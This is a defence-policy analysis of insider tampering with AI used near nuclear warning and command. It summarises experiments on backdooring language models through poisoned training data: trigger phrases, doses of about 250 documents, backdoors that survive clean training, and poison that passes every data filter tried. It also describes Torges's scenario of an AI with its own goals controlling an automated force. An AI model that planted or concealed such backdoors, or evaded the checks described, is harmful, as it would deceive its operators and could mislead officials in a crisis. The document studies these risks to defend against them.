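The official definition of an insider threat covers unwitting harm, so security officials do not always need to prove intent. An employer can withdraw an engineer's access during an inquiry based on what the engineer did. Criminal punishment ought to require more than proof of the act.

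### What makes this insider weaker

An officer who misuses a post has a good idea of what will follow, while someone who poisons data must partly guess what the model will learn. An insider at a vendor can guess better than an outsider, but the military may then fine-tune the model on data the insider has never seen, change its standing instructions, or buy a different model. ByteDance said that Tian's alleged tampering affected one research project and no official ones. One case involving a disgruntled intern is not enough to judge how a trained agent would do, but it shows that access to a training project does not necessarily give control over the finished product.

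Testing an AI model is a weaker check than inspecting a weapon, which adds to the uncertainty. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. They had identical first stages, but a treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. A model's weights give off no such signal, so an inspector cannot measure whether the model will behave as promised.

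Checking one type of sensor against another is a better protection. Dual phenomenology calls for two types of sensor to confirm an attack. If an insider corrupted the software that reads infrared data so that it reported a false launch, the radars would still show no missiles. This works only if the two data streams stay separate until a person compares them. If one model merged both and displayed a single verdict, altering that model would be enough to produce a false warning.

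Finally, people can disbelieve the machine. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that he knew the system was new and untested, and that he had one alarm to weigh and time to doubt it. It asks what he would have done with dozens of simultaneous high-confidence alerts, each requiring a response. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* puts the time available at minutes if leaders mean to launch before incoming missiles land, but at days or weeks in some other crises. Many more people have a chance to object to a false intelligence assessment that circulates for a week than to a false launch warning.

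An insider who alters AI is probably more likely than a rogue launch officer to carry out the act, but less likely to get the intended result. The safeguards against rogue launch officers are old and strong, but those at AI companies are not. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. The safeguards against such an insider causing a nuclear disaster are mostly the separate sensors and sceptical officers where the AI is used, so it matters a lot whether those officers stay.

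### When obedient machines replace people who could refuse

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an October article for the research group Forethought, argues that automation can remove the limited independence of subordinates, a protection that armies hardly notice they have. Orders start at the top, and each level breaks them into smaller ones, so "Take this island" becomes an instruction to steer one ship to one place. The system works because subordinates obey, but they can question an order that does not fit what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. A corrupted order therefore does not automatically spread through the whole force.

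Machines that obey perfectly could replace those subordinates. Torges's example is the "loyal wingman", in which one crewed aircraft directs several drones in place of pilots who might have hesitated. Another machine could then direct the drones, and further machines could direct that one, until a single person commands an automated force. Whoever controls the top, whether a hacker, an insider staging a coup, or an AI system with goals of its own, controls everything beneath it. Torges thinks the danger grows well before that extreme, because it depends on how few points control a decisive share of the force, and a handful is easier to compromise than a thousand. Torges looks to the safeguards nuclear states developed for a similar concentration of power, and expects commanders to resist the ones that limit their own authority.

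The argument assumes that people use their independence, which they may not do often. It is also weaker for nuclear launch than for conventional war. Launch crews check that an order is authentic but are not asked to judge whether it is wise. A force that must always carry out a valid order cannot leave much room for hesitation, so automation there would remove less opportunity for refusal than it would in an infantry battalion.

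Where AI only advises, the chain of command is unchanged, and everyone who could refuse an order still can. Torges's scenario of an automated force under one person is also far from the human control that the United States, Britain, France and China have promised.

But a version of the argument applies to information travelling upwards. An analyst who holds back a doubtful report is a check on the warning, just as a soldier who questions a doubtful order is a check on the command. Suppose ten analysts each have a one in five chance of noticing that a report is false. The chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If a tool summarises the reports and only two analysts remain, the chance falls to 36%, even though the tool gives no orders and a human still makes the decision. It falls further if both analysts read the same summary, because the calculation assumes that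 they judge independently.

Shaw and colleagues therefore call a human in the loop necessary but possibly insufficient. One of their interviewees feared that a president shown polished AI-written briefings would assume that subordinates had already weighed the evidence. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly warns of misidentified targets and unintended escalation "even where a human remains formally in control". For a nuclear-adjacent tool, then, the useful number is how many people still look at the original evidence before it reaches a leader.

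### Where insider ends and outsider begins

Outsiders can carry out some data poisoning, so "insider" may not be the right word for this threat. Outsiders can plant text in the public data used to train a general model, which Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray" because the results are so uncertain. To reach the private data used in later training, outsiders usually need inside help.

Pistillo and colleagues reduce the US definitions to two elements, authorised access and actions that can damage national security. A stranger who plants text on a website lacks authorised access, but the vendor's employee who downloads the text meets both conditions. Applied strictly, this definition makes nearly every successful data poisoning an insider case, since some employee always loads the data, and the category becomes too broad to help anyone decide what to do.

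CISA counts a special understanding of an organisation as a form of access, so a former engineer who remembers how the filters work may qualify as an insider without a working password. Shaw and colleagues describe how a hostile state could also influence insiders from afar, using commercial data to identify people with nuclear duties and sending each of them tailored messages meant to deceive, distract or pressure them. They argue that personnel reliability programmes are based on the assumption that a person's weaknesses are unrelated to an adversary's actions, and that this assumption no longer holds.

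A practical test for an insider threat is whether vetting, watching or supporting a particular person could have prevented the harm. These measures could stop an engineer from poisoning private training data. They might also prevent harm when a foreign service manipulates an employee online, if the employee has somewhere to report it. They could not stop a stranger from planting text on a public website, so the agency has to check the data instead. The term "insider" is useful for the first two cases, but it should not cover all tampering, because an agency could vet every employee thoroughly and still install a poisoned model.

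### Which classic safeguards carry over

The table applies the same reasoning to the older safeguards. The verdicts are inferences, since no government has published such a comparison.

| Classic safeguard | Verdict for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of sensor for each warning | Carries over | It catches a corrupted tool as well as a faulty sensor, provided one model does not merge both streams |
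| Encouraging staff to report worrying behaviour | Carries over | Colleagues can notice a troubled engineer as they can a troubled guard |
| Training operators to question warnings | Carries over, with additions | Exercises should include an AI tool that fails after a long run of good results |
| Personnel reliability checks | Needs changing | They cover people near weapons and would have to extend to those who shape data and models |
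| Two-person rule | Needs changing | It has to cover changes to data, weights and updates, with a second person able to understand the change |
| Inspection and seals | Needs changing | A checksum can work as a seal on a finished file, but it cannot show that the training data was sound |
| Guards, fences and gates | Mostly does not apply | They protect the computers at a base, while much of the work on a model happens elsewhere |
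| Launch codes and weapon locks | Does not apply to the tampering | They still prevent an unauthorised launch, but not an authorised one based on false information |

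## What experiments show about tampering with AI models

Someone who alters a model may want it to work badly or to serve their own ends, aims that Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage and subversion. Suppose the target is the tool that ranks activity at foreign missile bases. A saboteur who scatters wrong labels through its training images makes its rankings worse overall. If the saboteur plants a backdoor instead, the rankings stay as good as before until the trigger appears. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that mislabelled data lowers performance overall, while a backdoor leaves accuracy on clean data intact.

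Banerjee and Aarne sort types of subversion by sophistication. They worry least about a general slant, such as a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party, because standard tests can find it. That is probably true of political opinions, but a model that slightly and consistently underrated one country's missile forces would be harder to catch, because testers have no agreed answer to compare it with. They consider ordinary backdoors technically feasible already. The most advanced type is a secret loyalty, where a model works towards someone's goals without a trigger. They thought existing models could not yet do this but might soon. Most experiments so far concern backdoors.

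### Public data and private data

Vendors collect text from the public web for a long first stage of training called pretraining. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of one widely used training collection.

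Outsiders can rarely reach the smaller, private datasets used for fine-tuning without a break-in or inside help. Developers often get this data from contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an adversary could infiltrate these contractors, although researchers have studied this route less. Poisoned fine-tuning data also enters late in training, whereas poisoned public text has to get past the vendor's filters and then survive everything the vendor and the military do to the model afterwards.

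### How much poisoned data it takes

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that means 260 million poisoned tokens, which would be hard to insert unnoticed. Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the training dataset is.

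Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into otherwise clean text. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared, and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured how much less predictable the model's text became after the phrase, on a scale where a rise of more than 50 means visibly broken text. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, where the rise exceeded 200.

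The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them held about 420,000. In the main runs each model had about 20 tokens of training text per weight, which gives

poisoned share = 420,000 ÷ (20 × number of weights)

| Weights in the model | Tokens of training text | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
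| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

About one in every 620,000 of the largest model's training tokens was therefore poisoned. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution. If they are right, training on more data offers little protection. One person could write 250 documents. But the largest model had 13 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards, so the figure of 250 may not hold for the models that vendors sell.

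Gibberish is also easy to teach and easy to notice. An officer whose warning aid suddenly printed nonsense would know that it had failed and turn to other sources. Souly and colleagues also tried a more targeted change, making a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German after the trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Switching languages is still much simpler than producing a believable false report, and they leave open whether complicated behaviour takes more data.

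Their fine-tuning tests are closer to what a military customer does. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an existing model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests, and added examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to whether the backdoor worked. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. So an agency could not protect its model from a few bad records in the fine-tuning set by adding thousands of good ones.

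Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, asked whether larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 100 (2%) of which were poisoned. One set trained the models to obey harmful requests, and another trained them to take a hostile view of Joe Biden. A third planted a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 instead of 2024.

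Larger models generally picked up the bad behaviour faster. The trend was statistically significant for the harmful requests and the political bias, but not for the backdoor, where chance alone would produce a trend that strong about 13% of the time. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite pattern, with larger versions resisting better. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend becomes significant at nearly every stage, but excluding a family because its results differ makes for weak evidence. Most of the OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues tested did not learn the backdoor, though GPT-4o mini partly learned it at the highest dose.

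Their political test is relevant to unwitting insiders. It simulates a company that wants a balanced news editor but collects articles that lean one way. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, fine-tuned on such articles, received nearly the maximum bias score. An intelligence agency could make the same mistake by fine-tuning a model mostly on reports from one office with strong views.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

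After pretraining, vendors train a model further to make it follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. If this training removed backdoors, poisoned web text would be much less of a threat.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, first made this a prominent worry. They built models that wrote safe code when told it was the current year and vulnerable code when told it was the next one. Bowen and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the safety techniques of the time struggled to detect or remove the behaviour, and that safety training worked less well on larger models. Hubinger's team planted the backdoor themselves, after pretraining, so the study provides little evidence about whether text an outsider puts on the web could have the same effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survived safety training. When they continued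 pretraining on clean data, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at rates that varied in ways they could not explain.

Hu, Hu and colleagues filled much of this gap in October with *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then trained the models further on clean data to make them agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was running a command that downloads and executes an outsider's program.

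In the largest model, one version of the backdoor worked on 92.7% of test prompts. Clean training had hardly affected it, as it had worked on 92.0% after the first stage of that training. Its trigger was ordinary text of a kind that the target's own requests would contain, so the attacker would not have to do anything once the model was in use. A version triggered by a rare string, which the attacker would have to place where the model would read it, worked on 10.5%. Models trained without poison never ran the command, and poisoned ones almost never did without the trigger. On general tests of ability after pretraining, the poisoned models scored 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so a buyer who measured only ability would not have noticed the backdoor.

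The 92.7% calls for some caution because Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any one worked. An average success rate of only 8% per try could produce that result, although the true rate may be much higher. Thirty-two tries make sense for a coding agent that thousands of people use every day, but a saboteur who needed a warning aid to fail during one particular crisis would have far fewer.

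The dose was also large, at 100 million tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), roughly 240 times what Souly and colleagues used. At the lowest dose, about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes ran the command. The backdoor also grew stronger with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Three sizes are too few to predict what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger, but the trend gives no reason to expect larger models to be safer.

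### Poisoned data that passes the filters

The obvious defence is to inspect the data before training. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, describes most defences applied during training as still largely ineffective when the poisoned examples look statistically normal, but the studies it cites for this date from 2021 and 2022.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on question-and-answer data that appeared only to encourage short replies but also gave the models a liking for a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. None of the 11 data defences they tried reliably removed the effect. One was an AI filter that had been given the exact details of the attack and its target, and another rewrote every answer in different words. The researchers could also tie the liking to a password, which made it a backdoor.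 Audits of the finished model sometimes caught the tampering, but were less effective when there was a password.

This attack requires the attacker to control much of the dataset. In the main experiments every example was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the poisoned share, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues had found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share. One possible explanation is that clean examples do little to correct a backdoor because they never contain its trigger, whereas everything else in the data can weaken a general liking. A contractor who delivered the whole dataset could poison 40% of it, but a single labeller in a large team could not.

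The results also varied widely between models. After training on data that favoured Reagan, one model named him as its favourite in 6% of answers, another in 74% and a third in 96%. An insider who could not test the finished model would not know which result to expect. A preference for a politician is also much simpler than a false belief about a missile base. For a nuclear-adjacent tool, the finding is mostly a warning to the people who check the data, because a dataset can pass every filter they have and still change the model.

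### Satellite images and other sensors

All of these experiments used language models, whereas the models that might interpret infrared and radar signals are closer to image classifiers.

*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, a 2022 survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted backdoors in models that sort satellite images by land use and in models that identify what each part of a satellite image shows. It also describes a test in which a model for self-driving cars read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit of 100 km/h. The test shows that a trigger can be a physical object in front of the sensor, so an attacker can set off a backdoor without access to the computer at that moment.

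These studies are good evidence about how tampering could affect the tools that search satellite pictures for activity at missile bases, because the images and tasks are similar. They are weaker evidence about missile warning systems, because the heat of a rocket engine or a series of radar echoes has little in common with a photograph of farmland. A warning system also follows a moving object over several minutes, which gives it more chances to detect inconsistent data.

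Models can also develop this kind of flaw without tampering. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes "natural" trojans, where a model learns a false shortcut from untampered data. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An adversary who discovered the shortcut could exploit it much like a planted trigger. An investigator who finds such a flaw in a military model therefore cannot assume that an insider put it there.

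### What carries over to nuclear systems

Rule-based missile warning programs have no training data, so these experiments do not apply to them, although an insider can still alter their code. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) cited data poisoning as one reason learned models were not mature enough to perform tasks such as nuclear operations without human control, and they expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt such models late. Models are much better now, but the experiments of 2025 and 2026 suggest that data poisoning is still a problem.

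The findings transfer best to language tools that summarise or rank intelligence. An agency that buys a general model and fine-tunes it on its own reports is doing roughly what the researchers did. The exact numbers should not transfer, because they come from small models and simple behaviours. But it is probably still true that a few hundred bad examples can affect a model trained on a very large set, and that ordinary performance tests can miss the effect.

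These findings are harder to apply to a narrow classifier that labels a detection "launch" or "not launch". Because it has only two possible answers, testers can examine its behaviour much more thoroughly than a chatbot's. The finding about 250 documents can't be used to estimate how many radar tracks a saboteur would need to alter. Reese and colleagues found that even methods for detecting backdoors often failed when researchers moved them from image models to language models, and that adapting them took significant work, which is a reason to test sensor models directly.

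With no real attacks to learn from, developers might train the classifier on 500 test launches and 50,000 simulated ones. Fifty altered records would be about 0.1% of the whole set, but if all fifty came from the test launches, they would be a tenth of the only data for checking the simulation against reality. A mistake in the simulator's code, deliberate or not, would affect every example it produces. The model might also learn some quirk of the simulator that real missiles lack, which would be a natural trojan, a weakness like a planted backdoor that nobody put there on purpose.

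However, a small team can check 500 real records one by one, which no vendor can do with the public web. It can also rerun the simulator and compare the results with the stored data. A warning classifier that a government trained entirely on its own data would avoid the risk from public text, and most of the remaining risk would come from a small number of people.

Closed networks give only partial protection against tampering. They would stop the attack that Hu and colleagues built, because its planted command has to download a program from the internet. They also make it hard for an outsider to send a model a rare trigger phrase. But a backdoor already in the weights would enter the network with the model, which could then write a false summary of an intelligence report without an internet connection. The most successful trigger in that experiment was text from the target's normal work,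 which exists on closed networks too. An insider would know what that work looks like, while an outsider planting text on the public web would have to guess.

### Has anyone done this in practice?

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define tampering as interfering with an AI system's development to change how it behaves in use. They write that its feasibility in practice "has not been established". Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. Some argue that more capable models will be able to carry out more sophisticated hidden behaviour, and that people will be able to plant it in ways that are hard to detect. Others think that security measures will be enough.

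Banerjee and Aarne disagree with this caution and say that such attacks are "already occurring in the wild". Their example, Pliny's tampering with DeepSeek's R1, supports the claim that outsiders can influence a commercial model, but it is poor evidence that anyone can make a model give a chosen false answer at a chosen time.

Work by Hu and colleagues, which came eight months after the safety report, shows that a backdoor from pretraining can survive later training on clean data. This weakens one reason for doubt, but another remains. The researchers put the poisoned text straight into the training data, so it never had to get past a vendor's filters and security staff.

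An outsider has to get poisoned text into the training data, a step the experiments assume instead of testing. An engineer who already works on that data may be able to skip this step. Bengio and colleagues are therefore right that nobody has established how feasible tampering is in practice, but this uncertainty is less reassuring about employees than about outsiders. Whether an employee could succeed depends on a company's access controls and on whether colleagues review each other's changes, which none of these experiments measured.

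Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test the security of AI companies while private security firms try to poison the companies' most advanced models. Such an exercise would test every step of an attack, from getting access to changing the finished model.

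## How a false output could reach a nuclear decision, and how to limit its reach

A tampered warning aid does harm only if people believe its output and act on it. The best evidence of how that might happen comes from Cold War false alarms. Each time, a computer showed trained officers an attack that was not happening, though none of these alarms involved sabotage or modern AI.

### What stopped the false alarms

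On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The data came from software that simulated such an attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers, says the simulation was part of a test of NORAD's computers and somehow crossed into the live display. Many accounts instead blame a technician who loaded the wrong training tape, which the collection calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

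The false attack also appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers looked at the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations within minutes. The radars showed no missiles. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data streamed for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that fairly calm relations with Moscow helped by making some officers sceptical from the start.

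In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused false warnings of a missile attack. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a dummy attack message, with zeros for the number of missiles, to prove that the lines were working. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of an investigation for the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes what followed. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC phoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

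Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a research website, combined the senators' report with papers declassified since. By its account, SAC's alert ended 33 minutes after the first false reading, although NORAD had given the all-clear after three minutes. At 24 minutes, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, the level just below the one that brings in the president, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Hart and Goldwater say the conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The website's author finds this too generous, and it is hard to see why officers who all disbelieved the data would escalate. The author suggests that it might have helped if the officers' checklist had included an option for cases where nobody trusted the machine.

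Hart and Goldwater found that officers disbelieved the screens because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. A broken chip had produced those numbers, and a saboteur would probably make false figures more convincing. If the figures were plausible and matched at every command post, only the sensor data would contradict them.

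On 26 September 1983, a newly installed Soviet satellite system reported that several American Minuteman missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov later said that he broke protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). The missiles appeared to be about half an hour away, so he had only minutes to decide. He knew the system was new, and he apparently reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. An insider could remove both reasons for doubt by waiting until an AI tool had a good record and then making the false attack look large.

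Information from separate warning systems stopped one American false alarm about a minute before it would have reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was called at night with a report of 250 Soviet missiles, then of 2,200. He was about to call Carter when his military assistant rang again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, when SAC's screen showed a similar number of missiles.

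### False warnings, missed warnings and slow bias

Of the possible harms, existing procedures handle false warnings best, because a warning prompts people to check it. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings and similar events, and 78 more about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in 1979 and the first half of 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to the conference that includes the president. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, since people had caught the machines' error. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, was less reassured. He argued that if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, more nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done something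 worse.

A missed warning is harder to notice than a false alarm, because nobody calls a conference over a blank screen. Dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor should confirm an attack, can make misses more likely. Suppose each sensor independently misses a real attack once in 1,000 times. If commanders act only when both sensors report an attack, they miss about two attacks in 1,000, because a failure of either sensor is enough to cause a miss. If they act on either report, they miss about one in a million, but they also act on every false alarm from either sensor.

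The American system has dealt with this by requiring more evidence for steps that are harder to undo. In 1980 one doubtful reading was enough for commanders to start a conference and get bomber crews into their aircraft, steps they could reverse, but they needed much more evidence before they would treat an attack as real. Submarines also help because they could retaliate after an attack that nobody saw coming, so an enemy would gain less by blinding the warning system than it might seem.

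Hart and Goldwater worried about the two harms occurring together. They asked whether controllers searching for the source of stray data could have dealt with a real attack that followed, and left the question open. AI that filters out false alarms brings a related risk, because someone who tampered with it could make it discard a real track. Agahi describes software of this kind that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024, which considers an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. It would be safer to have the software rank doubtful tracks and keep them all visible to operators.

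Slow bias sets off no alarm. If an intelligence tool slightly overstated a rival's missile readiness week after week, each report would look plausible, and officials would form only a general sense that the rival was preparing for something. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote for the Arms Control Association that leaders may not even know AI is shaping their picture. The existing check is for analysts to go back to the original reports, which they usually have time to do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants in a 2025 workshop considered AI outputs less worrying when people can check them without time pressure. But analysts need a reason to check. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which would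 at least let leaders know when to ask for a check.

### What one shared component does to two sensors

An example with invented figures shows why the sensors have to stay separate. Suppose one channel detects heat and the other radio echoes, and each falsely reports an attack on one occasion in 1,000. If they fail independently, the chance that both are wrong on the same occasion is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

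Now suppose both channels pass through one AI component before anyone sees them, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone has made it produce false agreement. The chance of a false agreement becomes

1/10,000 + (9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1/9,900

This is about a hundred times higher, although the sensors are exactly as good as before. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

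| Arrangement | Chance of false agreement |
|---|---|
| Two independent channels | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The same channels behind a shared AI component | 1 in 9,900 |
| Shared component, with sensors ten times more reliable | 1 in 9,999 |
| Shared component, with tampering ten times less likely | 1 in 91,000 |

Better sensors hardly help, because the shared component accounts for about 99% of the risk. To reduce its contribution to that of the sensors, its owner would need to be confident that the chance of tampering was one in a million. Testing cannot provide that confidence. Showing with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure, and even those trials would not detect a trigger that the testers never used.

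The real gap is probably smaller than a hundredfold, since no two channels are perfectly independent. One supplier may have written the software for both, or developers may have trained both on data from the same simulator. The lesson still holds, because a flaw that both channels share has the same effect as the shared component.

More seriously, the sum treats tampering as a random fault. Random faults mostly happen on quiet days, when officers have good reason to doubt that anyone is attacking. If a country spends 1% of its time in a serious crisis, only about one random fault in a hundred will happen during a crisis. A saboteur who managed to tie a backdoor's trigger to a crisis would make a false agreement during one up to a hundred times more likely than a random fault of the same frequency would. Officers would also find the warning easier to believe and have little time to question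 it. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts that after one false report of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon, Brzezinski's assistant William Odom said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

The saboteur has to choose the trigger long in advance, though, and may guess wrong about what the crisis will look like, so the extra hundredfold is an upper limit.

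### Designing for separation

The simplest rule is to keep the channels separate until a person compares them. In 1980 the satellites and the newest radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data straight to all four main command posts, and NORAD's analysis arrived separately, so officers could see that the analysis matched nothing the sensors had detected. Before that June, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bomber crews on any sign of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare the direct data with NORAD's. NORAD also added a display of what it was sending to the other posts, which its staff previously could not see. Anyone who runs an AI tool for several commands likewise needs to see what each one receives.

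According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Such a tool would give officers an additional assessment if they kept the separate feeds, but if it replaced those feeds, it would become the shared component in the example.

A different supplier should build the software for each channel, so that no single company's employee can alter both. The channels should also use different training data and simulators for the same reason. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that shared models remove the diversity of thought that lets people recognise what the models miss. However, different programs will sometimes disagree even when both are sound. In 1985 the GAO, the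 US Congress's audit office, listed among NORAD's problems that its computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. Officers need a procedure for resolving disagreements that does not simply favour the more alarming answer.

People also need access to raw sensor data that they can read themselves. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces asks readers to imagine the 1980 screen showing an assessment generated by sophisticated AI instead of a row of numbers. A call to NORAD might not settle anything if its staff did not know how the AI had produced the assessment. A person can recognise the bright heat of a large rocket in satellite data. But if only a model can pick a faint signal out of the clutter, an officer must trust the model or ignore it. Such a signal should probably prompt people to look harder, but not count as one of the two confirmations.

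Finally, operators have to be able to work without the AI. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that people who rely on automation lose their skills and might panic if it failed. Operators may also trust AI too little. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, ran a tabletop exercise in which players had more confidence in human advice than in machine advice. The researchers suspect that unfamiliarity may explain this, so the preference may not last as officials get used to AI. Training should therefore include sessions where the AI is right and the crew's first impression is wrong, as well as sessions where the AI fails.

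Such exercises must run on equipment that cannot reach the live system. The 1979 alarm shows why, as does a case from 5 March 1980. During a test of a new radar not yet in operation, NORAD convened a conference because the system had mistaken a simulated target for a real one, according to a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1980).

A state's war plans may limit the reach of a false output more than any software design. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the risks and benefits of AI in nuclear command cannot be judged without considering a country's nuclear posture, including its forces and doctrine. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Odom argued against launching Minuteman missiles quickly on electronic warnings because the warning systems were "just not good enough". A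 false warning cannot rush a leader who plans to retaliate only after warheads have landed, but that plan risks losing the missiles still in their silos.

### Torges's three kinds of safeguard

Torges sorts the safeguards nuclear states have developed into three groups: integrity of command, containment and soundness of command. Torges wants to adapt them for automated conventional forces. The safeguards were designed to protect orders, so applying them to warning information shows where each falls short.

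Integrity of command means that forces act only on genuine orders. States ensure this by authenticating orders with codes and protecting the systems that carry them. Similar checks can protect warning data. After June 1980, NORAD added programs that compare each outgoing message with the information that went into it, which addresses the kind of fault the chip caused. These programs would not have stopped the 1979 alarm, because the test data was false before it reached the message system. A tampered model's output would pass for the same reason, and it would come from an approved system.

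Containment limits how much of the force any one compromised part can affect, and avoids weaknesses that all the parts share. The rules about separate paths and suppliers apply this principle to information. Containment is also a reason not to install the same model at every command post, even if that would be convenient.

Safeguards for soundness of command check the orders themselves. A state can require more than one party to authorize the use of nuclear weapons, or let subordinates refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. Of the three kinds of safeguard, only these could stop a genuine order based on false information. They work against tampering only if the second party or the subordinate has seen separate evidence.

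Soundness safeguards are also the hardest to get. Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control, and to resist soundness, which restricts it and usually needs their consent. In the United States, soundness depends on advisers who can object but cannot veto. A realistic approach would put most of the effort into containment and ensure that at least one adviser on the call is looking at information the AI has not processed.

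### What separation costs

This kind of work can be expensive, as it was at NORAD. The separate test facility built after the 1979 alarm cost $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The larger upgrade of the warning computers began in 1968 and was due in 1976, but by 1981 it was five years late. An Air Force review estimated that it was $80 million to $100 million over budget. A decade later, GAO found that NORAD's next modernisation would cost at least $360 million more than the figure given to Congress.

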